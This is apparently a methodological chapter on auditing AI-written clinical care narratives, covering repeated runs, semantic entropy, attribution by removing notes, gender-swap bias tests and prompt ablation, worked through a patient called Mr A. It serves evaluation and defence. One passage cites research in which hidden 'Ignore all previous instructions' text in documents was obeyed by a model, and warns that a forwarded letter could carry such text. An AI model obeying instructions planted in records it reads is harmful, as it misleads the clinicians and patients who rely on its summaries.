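The amount of variation a reviewer finds also depends on what they count. *Evaluation of a large language model for clinician-facing preoperative cost-communication preparation*, a study of patients awaiting knee replacement, repeated a classification task three times. The average scores were similar, but any two runs disagreed on 14 to 20 of the 408 classifications (95.1% to 96.6% agreement). *Same Patient, Different Order* (2026) describes a more worrying case, in which a small open model acted as a clinical agent and filed orders in a simulated patient record. The orders varied within all 43 groups of five identical runs,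 and in 28 groups a coded value, a dose or the substance to be tested was different. A benchmark that reports only whether the agent passed could give the same result each time despite these differences.

A fixed format can also make output look more stable than it is. Yang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Schema Enforcement and Structured-Output Stability in Locally Deployed LLMs*, had three small models edit 70 admission notes three times each. One model failed to produce usable output for 13 to 15 notes in each run, but 17 notes failed at least once, so a single run understated the problem. These failures disappeared when the software forced the models to follow a set structure, but the models still differed in how wordy they were and how well they preserved the numbers in the notes.

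### Twenty narratives about Mr A

The coordinator sends Mr A's unchanged notes and prompt 20 times over several days. The provider fixes the temperature at 1, so she expects some variation. Before reading the results, she decides what will count as the same claim. "Unable to climb stairs" counts as S4's claim about stairs, but "did not attempt stairs" doesn't. "Needs a care home" counts as S6, but "consider all options, including residential care" doesn't. If she made these choices afterwards, she might unconsciously favour the result she expected.

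The last column gives a 95% confidence interval, the range of true rates that fit the count reasonably well.

| Claim | Runs containing it | Result of the check against the notes | Range for the true rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| S1 and S2: background, the fall, no fracture | 20 of 20 | Supported | 84% to 100% |
| S3: two earlier falls, stated as fact | 20 of 20 | Source of the information lost | 84% to 100% |
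| S4: walks 20 metres with a frame | 20 of 20 | Supported | 84% to 100% |
| S4: could not manage stairs | 20 of 20 | Distorted | 84% to 100% |
| S5: amlodipine can cause dizziness | 12 of 20 | Not in the notes | 39% to 78% |
| S6: would benefit from residential care | 14 of 20 | Not in the notes | 48% to 85% |

The recommendation is the most important result. Whether the care team reads that Mr A would benefit from residential care depends partly on chance, which nobody who received only the first narrative could have known. The team should therefore not treat S6 as a finding about Mr A. The variation also makes it easy to request several drafts and choose a convenient one. If 70% of drafts include the recommendation, someone who requests three has a probability of 1 − 0.7³ ≈ 0.66 of getting at least one without it.

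The model includes the dizziness claim in only about three in five narratives. That rate is consistent with the claim coming from training, but the rate alone can't establish the source.

S4's claim about the stairs is as stable across the repeats as Mr A's age, but it is wrong, because he declined the test. The 20 repeats aren't independent evidence for the claim, because the same model reads the same words each time and can misread them in the same way. They show only that the error is unlikely to be a one-off, and correcting this draft won't prevent it in the next one. The model may also turn "declined" into "could not" for other patients, so the coordinator should search their files for "declined". S3 has the same problem in a milder form.

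The baseline applies only to this request and this deployment. Across repeated runs, Mrs B's notes might produce the same recommendation but different accounts of her medication. To learn about the system in general, an organisation has to repeat requests for a varied sample of cases. It usually learns more from 20 runs on each of ten files than from 200 runs on one.

### Disagreement as a sign of invention

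Some researchers also use disagreement between runs to detect invented content. They reason that a model that lacks the information will fill the gap arbitrarily, and differently each time. *Soft-Community Kernel Rényi Spectrum for Semantic Uncertainty Estimation in Large Language Models* uses the term "confabulation" for answers that a model produces without enough knowledge to support them.

The best-known method, semantic entropy, comes from Farquhar and colleagues. Software samples several answers to one question, groups those with the same meaning, and calculates

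SE = −Σ p(C) ln p(C),

where p(C) is the share of answers in group C. If ten answers all mean the same, the entropy is 0. If they split evenly between two meanings, it is about 0.69. High entropy is a warning that the answer may be wrong. *Challenges of Implementing LLMs in Clinical Practice* reports that the method detected errors better than the model's confidence in individual tokens did, and describes it as ready to use as a safety gate in clinical work.

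Later results don't support that much confidence. Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Too Consistent to Detect*, separated errors that varied between samples from errors that a model repeated in all 15 samples. On a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, semantic entropy scored between 0.82 and 0.92 at detecting the varying errors, but only between 0.36 and 0.54 on the repeated ones. Larger models made far fewer varying errors, while the number of repeated errors stayed about the same or rose slightly. If that pattern holds for current models, checking for disagreement between samples will catch a shrinking share of errors. The experiments used trivia and science questions and models that suppliers have since replaced, so the trend needs retesting.

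*From Tokens to Semantics* (Pawar, Ramanayake and colleagues, 2026) used seven test sets and somewhat newer models. Among the questions that a model answered with invented content, the share whose sampled answers all fell into one group ranged from 39% to 99%. The highest figure came from invented financial texts full of similar names and figures, much like a case file. That figure may be partly due to the measurement, because the researchers grouped whole answers by embedding similarity, which can miss a difference of one digit. On the same texts, a method that preserved small differences scored 0.75 for GPT-5.4, against 0.49 for ordinary semantic entropy, but for an older model the method did no better than chance.

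Combining disagreement with other signals seems to help. In *BEACON* (2026), semantic entropy alone scored 0.60, while a combination that included the stability of answers under paraphrase scored 0.81. D'Amario and colleagues ran their better-performing medical models ten times on each exam question and found that high consistency did not indicate a correct answer.

Disagreement between outputs can also suggest an error where there is none. Pawar and colleagues give the example of asking how many jurors sit in a criminal trial, where 6, 7, 12 and 15 are all acceptable answers because the number depends on the jurisdiction. Summaries can also vary harmlessly, because a model with a word limit may include a minor fact in one draft and leave it out of the next.

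Most of this research concerns short answers to questions. In a narrative, each claim needs its own measure, and *DECK* (2026) suggests the share of samples that state or imply the claim, which is the same as the baseline rate. It does not test the method on long texts, partly because software still has trouble matching claims when samples paraphrase or reorder them. The coordinator's rules about what counts as S4 or S6 solve this matching problem for one patient, but only because a person reads all 20 narratives.

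In Mr A's case, disagreement between drafts would have pointed to the dizziness claim and the recommendation, neither of which is in the notes. It would have missed the faulty claims in S3 and S4. It also can't reveal a fact that every draft omits. Running a different model might expose some of the stable errors. In Tan and colleagues' study, one model kept repeating a wrong answer on some questions, and a larger model from another developer consistently made the same error on only 9.6% of them. But two models can misread an ambiguous note in the same way.

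Disagreement between repeated drafts is most useful when a reviewer has nothing to check a claim against. The coordinator has the notes, and comparing one draft with them already exposed all four faulty claims. If the file were longer and she had less time, she could start with the claims that change between drafts, as long as she also checks the stable ones that would affect Mr A's care.

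## Removing and altering notes to see what the narrative depends on

The 20 narratives from the unchanged notes give the coordinator a baseline rate for each claim about Mr A. She can change the notes, send each new version 20 times and compare the counts. If a claim appears much less often when a note is removed, the claim depends on that note.

### Removing one note at a time

The simplest change is to delete one note and leave everything else as it was. Anyone who can read the model's probabilities can then calculate a leave-one-out score for each sentence:

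score of note i = log P(sentence | all notes) − log P(sentence | all notes except i).

Both probabilities also depend on the prompt and the sentences the model has already written. Suppose the model gives S3 a probability of 0.2 with all five notes and 0.0002 without N3. The first figure is 1,000 times the second, so N3's score is the natural logarithm of 1,000, or about 6.9. A score of zero means deleting the note made no difference to the sentence's probability. A negative score means the note made the sentence less likely.

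*Probabilistic Attribution For Large Language Models* (Shilpika, Graziani and colleagues, 2026) points out that these probabilities are easy to obtain from a model that runs locally, but not through a chatbot or a supplier's interface. A reviewer without them can count how often the claim appears over repeated runs, with and without the note. Counting takes more runs, but it measures how often the claim appears in any wording. If deleting a note made the model switch from "He has fallen twice before this year" to "He has had two previous falls", the leave-one-out score would change but the count would not.

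The coordinator deletes each note in turn. The table shows how many of 20 narratives contain each claim.

| Notes sent | S3: two earlier falls | S4: could not manage stairs | S5: amlodipine can cause dizziness | S6: residential care |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All five | 20 | 20 | 12 | 14 |
| Without N1 (GP) | 20 | 20 | 0 | 12 |
| Without N2 (ambulance crew) | 20 | 20 | 11 | 13 |
| Without N3 (ward) | 0 | 20 | 13 | 10 |
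| Without N4 (physiotherapist) | 20 | 0 | 12 | 4 |
| Without N5 (social worker) | 20 | 20 | 12 | 15 |

Removing N3 reduces S3 from 20 to 0, so the model's report of the earlier falls depends on the ward's note. S4's claim about the stairs depends just as completely on N4, although N4 doesn't support it. *ContextCite* (Cohen-Wang, Shah and colleagues, 2024) gives such cases as a reason to test dependence as well as support. A search for notes that support a false statement may find nothing, whereas removing notes shows which one the model misread.

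The claim about dizziness depends on N1, which mentions amlodipine but not dizziness. The model apparently combines the drug's name from the note with a side effect it learned in training. Neither is enough by itself, so the claim can't be traced to just one of them.

S6 falls from 14 to 4 without N4. If N4 made no difference, a gap this large in either direction would occur by chance only about four times in 1,000. Because the coordinator compared five notes, she multiplies this probability by five, but the result is still only 2%. The fall from 14 to 10 without N3 is inconclusive, because chance would produce a gap that large about one time in three.

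The row for N5 is worrying for a different reason. The recommendation is about as common when the model isn't told that Mr A wants to go home as when it is. Twenty runs may be too few to detect a moderate effect, but the team has no sign that his wishes influence a recommendation about where he should live.

### When two notes contain the same fact

Suppose the social worker had also written "two earlier falls this year" in N5. If the coordinator deleted either N3 or N5, the model could still take the falls from the other note. S3 would appear in 20 of 20 narratives each time, so both notes would score zero. Only deleting the fact from both notes would bring S3 down to 0.

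Yuan, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *One Fact, Many Places*, measured how often removing a single copy of a fact misleads a reviewer. They gave four models the relevant pages of long PDF documents and asked questions whose answers appeared in more than one place. They then put grey boxes over either the place that the benchmark listed as the source or every copy they had found (for the one model that read text, they replaced the lines with a marker). Depending on the model, 41% to 56% of the originally correct answers stayed correct when only the listed source was hidden but failed when every known copy was. In these cases, a reviewer who hid only the listed source would have wrongly concluded that the answer didn't depend on the fact. With OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol, 94% of the correct answers stayed correct when only the listed source was hidden, and 53% when every known copy was.

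The researchers had only 25 to 32 such answers from each model, and they deliberately chose pages with copies. But copies are also common in ordinary documents. For about a fifth of the applicable questions in one benchmark sample, the document contained an exact copy of a required fact elsewhere. Among questions about financial reports, the share was 14 of 26. Copies are probably at least as common in case files, since professionals often repeat a patient's history before adding anything new.

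The remedy is to delete the fact everywhere it appears and leave the rest of each note in place. In Mr A's five lines this takes a minute. In a long file, a search for "fall" would miss "went over in the garden". Yuan and colleagues tried two automatic searches. Matching key words and numbers found 88% of the pages with copies, but only a quarter of the pages it picked out contained one. When a model also checked each match, about two-thirds of the pages picked out contained a copy, but the search found only 55% of the pages with copies. A person still has to look for copies of any fact that matters.

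### Random subsets and averages

ContextCite, the method that Cohen-Wang and colleagues introduced, removes many parts of the input at once. It works in four steps:

1. Software splits the notes into sentences and makes random subsets, in which each sentence has an even chance of being left out.
2. For each subset, the model calculates the probability of the sentence under investigation.
3. The software converts each probability p into log-odds, log(p ÷ (1 − p)), which have no upper or lower limit and so suit a linear model better.
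4. It fits a linear model that predicts the log-odds from which sentences were present. The fitting method, called LASSO, sets the weights of unimportant sentences to zero, and the remaining weights are the scores.

Setting most weights to zero saves work because a statement usually depends on only a few sentences. In one example with a 98-sentence input, 32 random subsets were enough, while leave-one-out would need 98 deletions. In tests on two small models, ContextCite with 32 subsets matched or beat leave-one-out, attention-based scores and text-similarity scores. However, ContextCite has to fit a new linear model for every statement it explains (*Learning to Attribute with Attention*, 2025).

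ContextCite divides credit between duplicate notes. Suppose the log-odds of S3 are 4 when N3, N5 or both are present, and −4 when both are missing. The best-fitting linear model gives each note a weight of 4 (before LASSO shrinks it), whereas N3 would get 8 if it alone contained the fact. The fit is poor because it predicts log-odds of 2 with one note and 6 with both, instead of 4. In practice, Yuan and colleagues found that when copies were present, the listed source received about a third of its usual score, but all the copies together received about as much as a single source normally would.

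Shapley values divide the credit by an exact rule from game theory, which originally shared out a payoff among cooperating players. Chen, Hou and colleagues (2026), in *Shapley Context Pruning*, apply the rule to sentences in a model's input. If n is the number of notes and v(S) is the share of narratives that contain the claim when the model receives only the notes in subset S, the value of note i is

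φᵢ = Σ [ |S|! (n − |S| − 1)! ÷ n! ] × [ v(S with i) − v(S) ],

where the sum covers every subset S that lacks note i. This is the average change that the note makes when someone adds the notes one at a time in every possible order.

With the earlier falls in both N3 and N5, N3 changes the result only if N5 isn't there yet. Eight subsets contain neither note. The empty one has a weight of 1/5, the three with one other note 1/20 each, the three with two others 1/30 each, and the one with all three others 1/20. N3's value is therefore

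1/5 + 3/20 + 3/30 + 1/20 = 1/2.

N5 also gets 1/2, and the other three notes get 0. Chen and colleagues likewise found that leave-one-out scores for duplicated sentences fell almost to zero, while Shapley values did not.

The drawback is that each added note doubles the number of runs. Five notes have 2⁵ = 32 subsets, so 20 runs of each would give the coordinator 640 narratives to read. Twenty notes have more than a million subsets. Software can estimate the values by adding the notes in a limited number of random orders, and Chen and colleagues used 50 orders for questions with about ten sentences. The values also depend on how accurately v is measured. *MaxShapley* (2025) describes a language model judge that gave scores of 1.0 and 0.3 to two answers with the same meaning. An average over many subsets would include that inconsistency.

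For a short file, reading the notes for duplicates and deleting the repeated fact takes less work and gives a clearer answer. The averages are more useful for long files and for finding text that nobody expected to matter. When Cohen-Wang and colleagues hid instructions such as "Ignore all previous instructions" in documents and the model followed them, ContextCite ranked the hidden text first more than 95% of the time. A letter forwarded into a care file could contain such an instruction.

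The influence score in *Quantifying Document Impact in RAG-LLMs* (Gerami, Faghih and Duraiswami, 2026) doesn't require probabilities. It compares how much the meaning of repeated answers varies when the model receives one document with how much it varies when the model receives all of them. Gerami et al. replaced one of five documents with a false one and collected 3,000 wrong answers. The false document had the highest score in 86% of cases, compared with 20% by chance. But a prompt that asked for the false document did nearly as well, at 73% to 87%. The score also covers the whole answer, so it can't show which claim in a narrative depends on which note.

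### Influence through text the model has already written

A leave-one-out score can miss N4's effect on the recommendation. When the software calculates the probability of S6 without N4, the input still includes the model's earlier sentences, including the statement that Mr A "could not manage stairs". S6 may therefore remain likely, in which case N4 will get a low score even if it led to S4 and S4 led to S6.

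Walker and Ewetz (2025), in *Explaining the Reasoning of Large Language Models Using Attribution Graphs*, address this with a method called CAGE. For each sentence the model writes, CAGE uses an existing scoring method, such as deletion, to measure the direct influence of every earlier sentence, including the model's own. It changes negative scores to zero and scales the rest to add up to 1. It then draws an arrow from each earlier sentence to the later one, labeled with the score. The influence along a path is the product of the scores on its arrows, and a note's total influence on a sentence is the sum over all paths from the note to that sentence.

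Suppose S6 gets 0.5 of its direct influence from S4, 0.2 from S3, 0.2 from N4 and 0.1 from N1. Suppose also that S4 depends only on N4, and S3 only on N3. The totals for S6 are

- N4: 0.2 + 0.5 × 1 = 0.7
- N3: 0.2 × 1 = 0.2
- N1: 0.1.

Direct scores alone would give N4 0.2 and leave out N3. For a longer text, software does the same calculation with a table A of all the direct influences. The total is A + A² + A³ + …, which equals A(I − A)⁻¹, where I is the identity matrix.

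Walker and Ewetz tested CAGE on four small open models with five ways of measuring direct influence. In one test, they added irrelevant sentences to maths problems and checked whether the scores covered all the sentences needed for the answer. CAGE did better than direct scores in 17 of 20 comparisons, by 40% on average. In another, they deleted the highest-scoring sentences first to see how quickly the original answer became unlikely. CAGE did better in all 80 comparisons in the main results, with an average improvement of 16% on maths problems and 11% on the other two tasks.

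The researchers present the graph as a simplified account of influence, not a description of the model's internal computation. One simplification that matters for care reviews is that CAGE changes negative influences to zero. Mr A's wish to go home ought to make residential care less likely, but CAGE would record that influence as zero. The method also needs all the text the model wrote before the sentence in question. If a supplier withholds the reasoning text, the graph can't show any path that runs through it.

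The coordinator's counts include indirect influence because the model generates the whole narrative again on each run, along with any reasoning. The fall in S6's count from 14 to 4 without N4 therefore includes any indirect influence N4 had. But she can't tell from the counts whether the recommendation depends on the physiotherapist's note directly or through the sentence about stairs.

### When the model already knows what a note says

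If the file had included a sixth document, a drug reference extract stating that amlodipine can cause dizziness, that extract would fully support S5. But the model already writes the claim in 12 of 20 narratives without the extract, so removing it could only lower the rate to about 60%. If the model always mentioned dizziness because of its training, removing the extract would change nothing, and the extract's score would be about zero.

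Trinh, Zhu and Szyller (2026), in *How Context Attribution Handles What the Model Already Knows*, studied this effect by controlling what the models knew. They trained a copy of each of three open models on a collection of cybersecurity documents. They then prepared 1,987 multiple-choice questions, each with six passages: three from that collection and three from documents the trained copies had never seen.

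The researchers applied four attribution methods to the original models and the trained copies, and compared how each method ranked the passages. A score of 1 means identical rankings, and agreement on the highest-ranked passages counts most.

| Method | How it scores a passage | Llama 3 8B | Qwen 3 8B | Qwen 3 32B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ContextCite | Linear model fitted to random subsets | 0.42 | 0.39 | 0.56 |
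| TokenShapley | Shapley-style values for single tokens | 0.43 | 0.42 | 0.46 |
| AttriBoT | Fast approximation of leave-one-out | 0.36 | 0.34 | 0.47 |
| TracLLM | Search combined with leave-one-out scores | 0.36 | 0.34 | 0.37 |

Both versions of a model received the same passages and questions, so the rankings changed because of what the model had learned. Some of the disagreement may be noise, since Yuan and colleagues found ContextCite's rankings only moderately stable when they doubled the number of random subsets. But noise wouldn't explain why scores from the three methods that rely on the response's probability fell after training.

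Trinh and colleagues also tested whether the scores could separate passages the model had learned from passages that were new to it. The best result for any method was 52%, compared with 50% for guessing. A reviewer therefore can't use these scores to tell which of a narrative's claims came from the notes and which came from training.

The researchers call the changed scores unfaithful because a passage that supports the answer should count whether or not the model already knows its content. But a score near zero is correct if it is meant to measure whether the claim would change without the note. It doesn't mean the note is irrelevant. The drug reference would still be the only document in the file that supports the claim about dizziness, and a team that deleted it because of its low score could no longer check S5.

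Deleting a note doesn't remove what the model learned in training, but altering the note can show whether a detail came from the note or from training. The coordinator could change "dizziness" in the extract to "ankle swelling", another real side effect of amlodipine. If the narratives then mentioned swelling instead, the model would be using the extract, even though removing it had made little difference.

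### Changing a fact or the order of the notes

The same approach can show how the model interprets the stair test. The coordinator changes the result in N4 but not the 20 metres or the frame.

| Wording in N4 | Narratives with "could not manage stairs" | Narratives recommending residential care |
|---|---|---|
| "declined the stair test" (original) | 20 of 20 | 14 of 20 |
| "unable to complete the stair test" | 20 of 20 | 15 of 20 |
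| "completed the stair test" | 0 of 20 | 5 of 20 |

The model responds to the test result, because the claim disappears when Mr A completes the test, but it writes the same thing whether he declined or failed. Checking S4 against N4 had already exposed this error in the text. The altered notes suggest that the error also affects the recommendation, since the model recommends residential care much less often when he completes the test (5 times rather than 14). A gap that large would arise by chance about one time in 100.

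The order of the notes can matter too. Gerami and colleagues cite research showing that models with very long inputs recall the beginning and end better than the middle. The coordinator reverses Mr A's notes, so that N5 comes first. The counts for S3 to S6 barely change, but his wish to go home, which none of the original 20 narratives mentioned, now appears in 7. A gap that large would occur by chance less than one time in 100. The team could put the patient's wishes at the top of every file, although they should check that this works for other patients. Reversing five notes leaves N3 in the middle, so a fuller test would move each note to several positions.

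### Mr A and Mrs A

To test whether the patient's sex affects the recommendation, the coordinator changes "Mr" to "Mrs" in the file's heading. The notes contain no pronouns, so she doesn't have to change anything else. Residential care now appears in 18 of 20 narratives, up from 14.

This looks like a large difference, but Fisher's exact test shows that it could easily be chance. The two groups contain 32 recommendations among 40 narratives. If sex made no difference, any 20 of the 40 narratives would be equally likely to be the ones about Mrs A. The probability that her group contains exactly k of the recommendations is

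C(20, k) × C(20, 32 − k) ÷ C(40, 32),

where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items from a. The results for 18, 19 and 20 are 0.096, 0.020 and 0.002, which add up to about 0.118. Before the test, the coordinator had no reason to expect a difference in one particular direction, so she doubles this figure to include equally large gaps in Mr A's direction. The p-value is about 0.24.

She has therefore not shown whether the model treats Mr A and Mrs A differently. A rough 95% confidence interval for the difference runs from 4 percentage points fewer recommendations for Mrs A to 44 points more.

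The number of runs she needs depends on the smallest difference she wants to detect. For true rates p₁ and p₂ with an average of p̄, the usual estimate for 80% power (an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the 5% significance level) is

n = [1.96 √(2p̄(1 − p̄)) + 0.84 √(p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂))]² ÷ (p₁ − p₂)².

With rates of 70% and 90%, this gives about 62 runs in each group. Fisher's test is more conservative than the test behind this formula, so she would need about 72 to be safe. She should choose the number before she starts, because if she kept adding runs and stopped as soon as the p-value dropped below 0.05, she would find a "significant" difference far too often.

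Even a clear result would apply only to this file, so an organisation that wants to test the system has to swap the sex in many patients' files.

### Care records with gender swapped

Rickman (2025) did this at the London School of Economics with real records from a London local authority, in *Evaluating gender bias in large language models in long-term care*. The texts were social workers' descriptions of older people's needs, each 200 to 500 words long. Rickman excluded texts that would not describe a comparable situation after a swap, such as those mentioning domestic violence or a mastectomy.

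Rickman used Llama 3 to copy each text, which corrected typing errors, and then to produce a gender-swapped version of the clean copy. Both versions had been through the same software, so the corrections could not cause a difference between them. After a check that the sentence and word counts matched, 617 pairs remained. Four models summarised both versions of each text at six maximum lengths, which gave 29,616 summaries.

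| Model | Words about physical health, women / men | Other results |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma (Google, 2024) | 14,391 / 15,065 | More words about mental health and appearance for men; "complex" 105 times for women, 167 for men |
| Llama 3 (Meta, 2024) | 13,696 / 13,618 | No significant difference on any measure |
| BART (Meta, 2019) | 6,735 / 6,734 | More subjective language for men overall, but "emotional" 33 times for women, 6 for men |
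| T5 (Google, 2019) | 5,568 / 5,640 | "happy" 346 times for women, 472 for men |

Gemma used about 5% more words on physical health for men than for women. The average difference is small, but some pairs differ in ways that could affect care. For one man, Gemma listed delirium, a chest infection and Covid-19 after a fall. When the same patient was presented as a woman, it mentioned only "subsequent health complications". It described an 84-year-old man living alone as having a complex medical history, no care package and poor mobility. It described the equivalent woman as independent "despite her limitations".

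A claim-by-claim check of either summary might find nothing false. Rickman searched all the summaries for 54 medical terms and found only 18 cases where a model had added one that wasn't in the original text. The differences in Gemma's summaries came mainly from what it left out about women.

Two precautions in the study are worth copying. Rickman tested the measuring tools on the original texts before using them on the summaries, and rejected a sentiment-scoring model that gave different scores to texts that differed only in gender. An organisation that uses a language model to compare narratives about men and women should test it the same way. Rickman also corrected for the number of comparisons, because among thousands of words some would differ by chance.

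Statistical significance is still a poor guide to harm in a single case. BART used "unwise" 12 times for women and 5 times for men, which is not a significant difference. But Rickman points out that if a summary says even once that a woman makes unwise decisions about her care, and the summary for an otherwise identical man doesn't, a professional might act differently in her case.

All four models are old, so a hospital should not use these results to choose a current model. Llama 3 may also have done well partly because it prepared the texts it later summarised. Still, two models released in the same year behaved very differently on the same records, so a hospital has to test the one it uses. Rickman has published the code, along with about 400 synthetic case notes on which Gemma and Llama 3 gave similar results.

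Later tests have applied the method to other clinical tasks. *Generative pre-trained transformer reinforces historical gender bias in diagnosing women's cardiovascular symptoms* swapped the gender in 50 real patient notes and sent GPT-4o 10,000 prompts, averaging 100 per version of each note. The study reports a significant difference in diagnostic accuracy. *Evaluating the Presence of Sex Bias in Clinical Reasoning* (2026) compares the diagnoses that models suggest for male and female versions of 50 invented cases. It distinguishes lists that contain different diagnoses from lists that only rank the same ones differently. Care teams could similarly distinguish a narrative that omits a patient's wishes from one that puts them last.

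### Whether altered notes are a fair test

A supplier might object that altered notes are unnatural and that a model may behave oddly when it receives them. Mr A's file shows how easily this can happen. Without N2, no note describes the fall on 9 March, but N3 still refers to "two earlier falls", so the model has to interpret "earlier" without a description of the later fall. Changing "Mr" to "Mrs" also suggests that the patient is or was married. A woman called Mrs A who lives alone may look like a widow, and the model might respond to her apparent widowhood instead of her sex.

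Smaller edits reduce the problem. The coordinator could use "Ms" and delete only the phrase about earlier falls instead of the whole of N3. *Sense and Sensitivity* (2026), a study of models that advise on how urgently patients need care, swaps pronouns, phrases such as "52-year-old male" and words such as "mother". It instructs the editing model to leave all other medical content unchanged. *EQUITRIAGE* (2026), an audit of emergency triage, changes both gender and first name in its main test, and only one of them in other versions. If changing the name but not the gender affected the results as much as changing the gender, the audit would have no evidence that gender was responsible.

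The coordinator should rerun the unedited notes alongside the altered ones, so that an unannounced change to the model affects both groups. To see how much of an effect comes from editing in general, she can also make an edit that shouldn't matter, such as moving the fall from the kitchen to the hallway. Yuan and colleagues similarly covered random lines with the same total area as the important ones. This changed between 4% and 10% of answers, far fewer than covering every copy of the fact did. If moving the fall changed the recommendation as often as changing Mr A's sex did, the result would show that the model is sensitive to small edits rather than biased.

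Some differences will remain after every control and still be justified. Certain conditions are more common in one sex, and Rickman acknowledges that gender should sometimes affect what a summary contains. But Mr A's five notes contain no obvious medical reason to recommend residential care more often for a woman. So if a larger test confirmed the gap, the hospital would need to ask the supplier for an explanation and stop using the recommendations until it had one.

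## Changing the prompt to see what the instructions contribute

None of Mr A's five notes recommends anything, yet 14 of the 20 original narratives recommend residential care. Removing the physiotherapist's note cut the count to 4, but that doesn't explain why the model makes recommendations at all. The prompt might explain it, and the coordinator can test the prompt the same way as the notes.

### Rewording and removing instructions

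In a paraphrase test, the coordinator rewords the prompt without changing what it asks for, and the claims in the narrative should stay the same. If "summarise the notes" usually led the AI to recommend residential care and "condense the notes" usually led it to recommend support at home, the recommendation would depend on a verb that nobody on the care team had thought about. A colleague who worded the request differently could get a different answer for the same patient, so the team shouldn't rely on a claim that changes with the wording.

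In a removal test, she deletes or reverses an instruction, and the claims that depend on it should change as she predicted. If nothing changes, the instruction has no detectable effect on that file, which is serious when the instruction is a safeguard. Suppose the supplier's system prompt contains "Use only the notes", but the claim that amlodipine can cause dizziness appears about as often with that instruction as without it. The hospital then can't count the instruction as a control on unsupported content.

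Deleting an instruction may change nothing because the model ignores it, another instruction duplicates it, or the model would have written the same thing anyway. *Evaluating and Improving LLM Self-Modeling* (2026) describes a prompt that asked a model to calculate how long workers need to finish a puzzle, then report a smaller number than it had calculated. The model ignored the instruction to report a smaller number in all five samples, so deleting it changed nothing. Deleting the puzzle's size and the workers' speeds changed only one answer in five, although the calculation was impossible without them. The model guessed a small number of hours, and the guess usually matched the original answer of 1. Part of a prompt can therefore be essential to a sound answer and still look unimportant in a removal test.

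### Running the tests

1. List every instruction, including the ones that are easy to overlook. "For the care review" tells the model who will read the summary, and a word limit tells it how selective to be.
2. Write down which claims should change when each instruction is missing.
3. Remove one instruction at a time and send each version 20 times. If a deletion leaves the request unclear, reverse the instruction instead, for example with "Do not make a recommendation".
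4. Write at least three paraphrases of the whole prompt and ask a colleague to check that they request the same thing.
5. Keep the notes, their order, the model version, the route and the settings fixed, and rerun the original prompt alongside the new versions.
6. Count claims by the rules used for the baseline, and compare the rates with the same test as for altered notes.

Deleting an instruction also shortens the input, which can itself affect the output. *VibeMemBench* (2026), a benchmark for coding agents that reuse records of earlier work, tested whether instructions left in those records were causing failures. Deleting the suspect lines added an average of 0.60 successes per four attempts, but deleting the same number of other lines at random added 0.48. Most of the benefit apparently came from shortening the text. A reviewer can control for this by replacing an instruction with a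 neutral one of similar length.

Paraphrases need checking because a small change of wording can alter a request. In *Same Patient, Different Words, Different Diagnosis?*, Alkaeed, Qayyum and colleagues (2026) had a model reword medical questions. They accepted a rewording only if at least two of three entailment models agreed that it and the original implied each other, and two language models and a clinician then reviewed the result. Of 2,000 rewordings, 1,776 passed the entailment check and 1,761 also passed the review. For a two-sentence prompt, a colleague can apply the same rule by checking whether both versions contain exactly the same requests.

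Reviewers have to compare the narratives' claims, because a strict comparison of wording exaggerates the differences. *Flaw or Artifact?* (Hua, Tang and colleagues, 2025) tested seven models on six benchmarks with 12 prompt templates. It found that much of the apparent sensitivity to prompts came from scoring methods that miss correct answers when they are worded unexpectedly. A program that searched Mr A's narratives for "residential care" would similarly miss "a care home".

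### The instructions in Mr A's prompt

In its prompt, the care team asks the model to summarise the notes, write for the care review, stay under 120 words and end with a recommendation. The coordinator keeps the request for a summary, since there would be nothing to test without it, and changes the other three instructions one at a time. The table shows how many of 20 narratives contain each claim.

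| Prompt | S4: could not manage stairs | S5: amlodipine can cause dizziness | S6: residential care | Wants to go home |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 20 | 12 | 14 | 0 |
| Without "for the care review" | 20 | 11 | 12 | 1 |
| Limit raised from 120 to 200 words | 20 | 17 | 13 | 16 |
| Without "End with a recommendation" | 20 | 11 | 1 | 2 |
| "Write in complete sentences" in place of "End with a recommendation" | 20 | 13 | 2 | 1 |
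| Three paraphrases, 20 runs each | 20, 20, 20 | 12, 10, 13 | 13, 15, 12 | 0, 1, 0 |

Without "End with a recommendation", S6 falls from 14 to 1. If the instruction made no difference, a gap this large in either direction would occur by chance about four times in 100,000. Replacing the instruction with neutral text has nearly the same effect as deleting it, so prompt length isn't responsible. The instruction makes the model recommend something, and the physiotherapist's note influences what it recommends. The care team had asked for a recommendation, and the model supplied one even though no note contained one.

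The team should keep checking for recommendations even after deleting the instruction. One case in 20 is compatible with a true rate of up to 25%, and other models add recommendations unasked. *Adversarial Evaluation of Large Language Models for Patient-Friendly Radiology Report Summarization* (Paschali, Aali and colleagues, 2026) examined 105 summaries that GPT-5-mini wrote from a one-sentence request for a patient-friendly version. It found 100 pieces of unsupported content in the 66 summaries that at least two of three assessors had flagged, and 45 of those pieces were recommendations for follow-up.

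With a higher word limit, 16 of 20 narratives mentioned Mr A's wish to go home, compared with none of the originals. The original limit therefore caused most of the omission, even though there was room for the wish. The first narrative had only 53 words, and "He wants to go home and his daughter is worried" would have added ten. The limit apparently affects how much the model leaves out, as well as how long the narrative can be. A direct instruction to include the patient's wishes might work better than a higher limit, but testing it would require another 20 runs.

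The longer limit may also lead the model to add more unsupported details. The dizziness claim appears in 17 narratives instead of 12, but chance would produce such a gap about one time in six. More runs could show whether the limit has this effect.

S4's mistaken claim about the stairs appears in every narrative under every prompt tested, so the team would have to correct it some other way, perhaps by adding an instruction to report a declined test as declined.

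The three paraphrases gave 13, 15 and 12 recommendations of residential care, consistent with the original 14. The coordinator had also considered ending the prompt with "recommend a placement", but her colleague rejected it as a paraphrase because it assumes that Mr A has to move. When she tried it anyway, all 20 narratives recommended residential care. A gap as large as the one between 14 and 20 would occur by chance about one time in 50.

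### Evidence from reworded medical questions

Alkaeed and colleagues used their checked rewordings to test 16 small open models on 200 multiple-choice questions. Depending on the model and the question set, 7% to 17% of the rewordings changed the answer. On 15% to 37% of the questions, at least one rewording turned a right answer into a wrong one or the reverse. Random sampling can't explain this, because the researchers always took the most probable option. Reframing the question and replacing clinical terms with everyday language were among the most disruptive changes. Expanding abbreviations usually had less effect.

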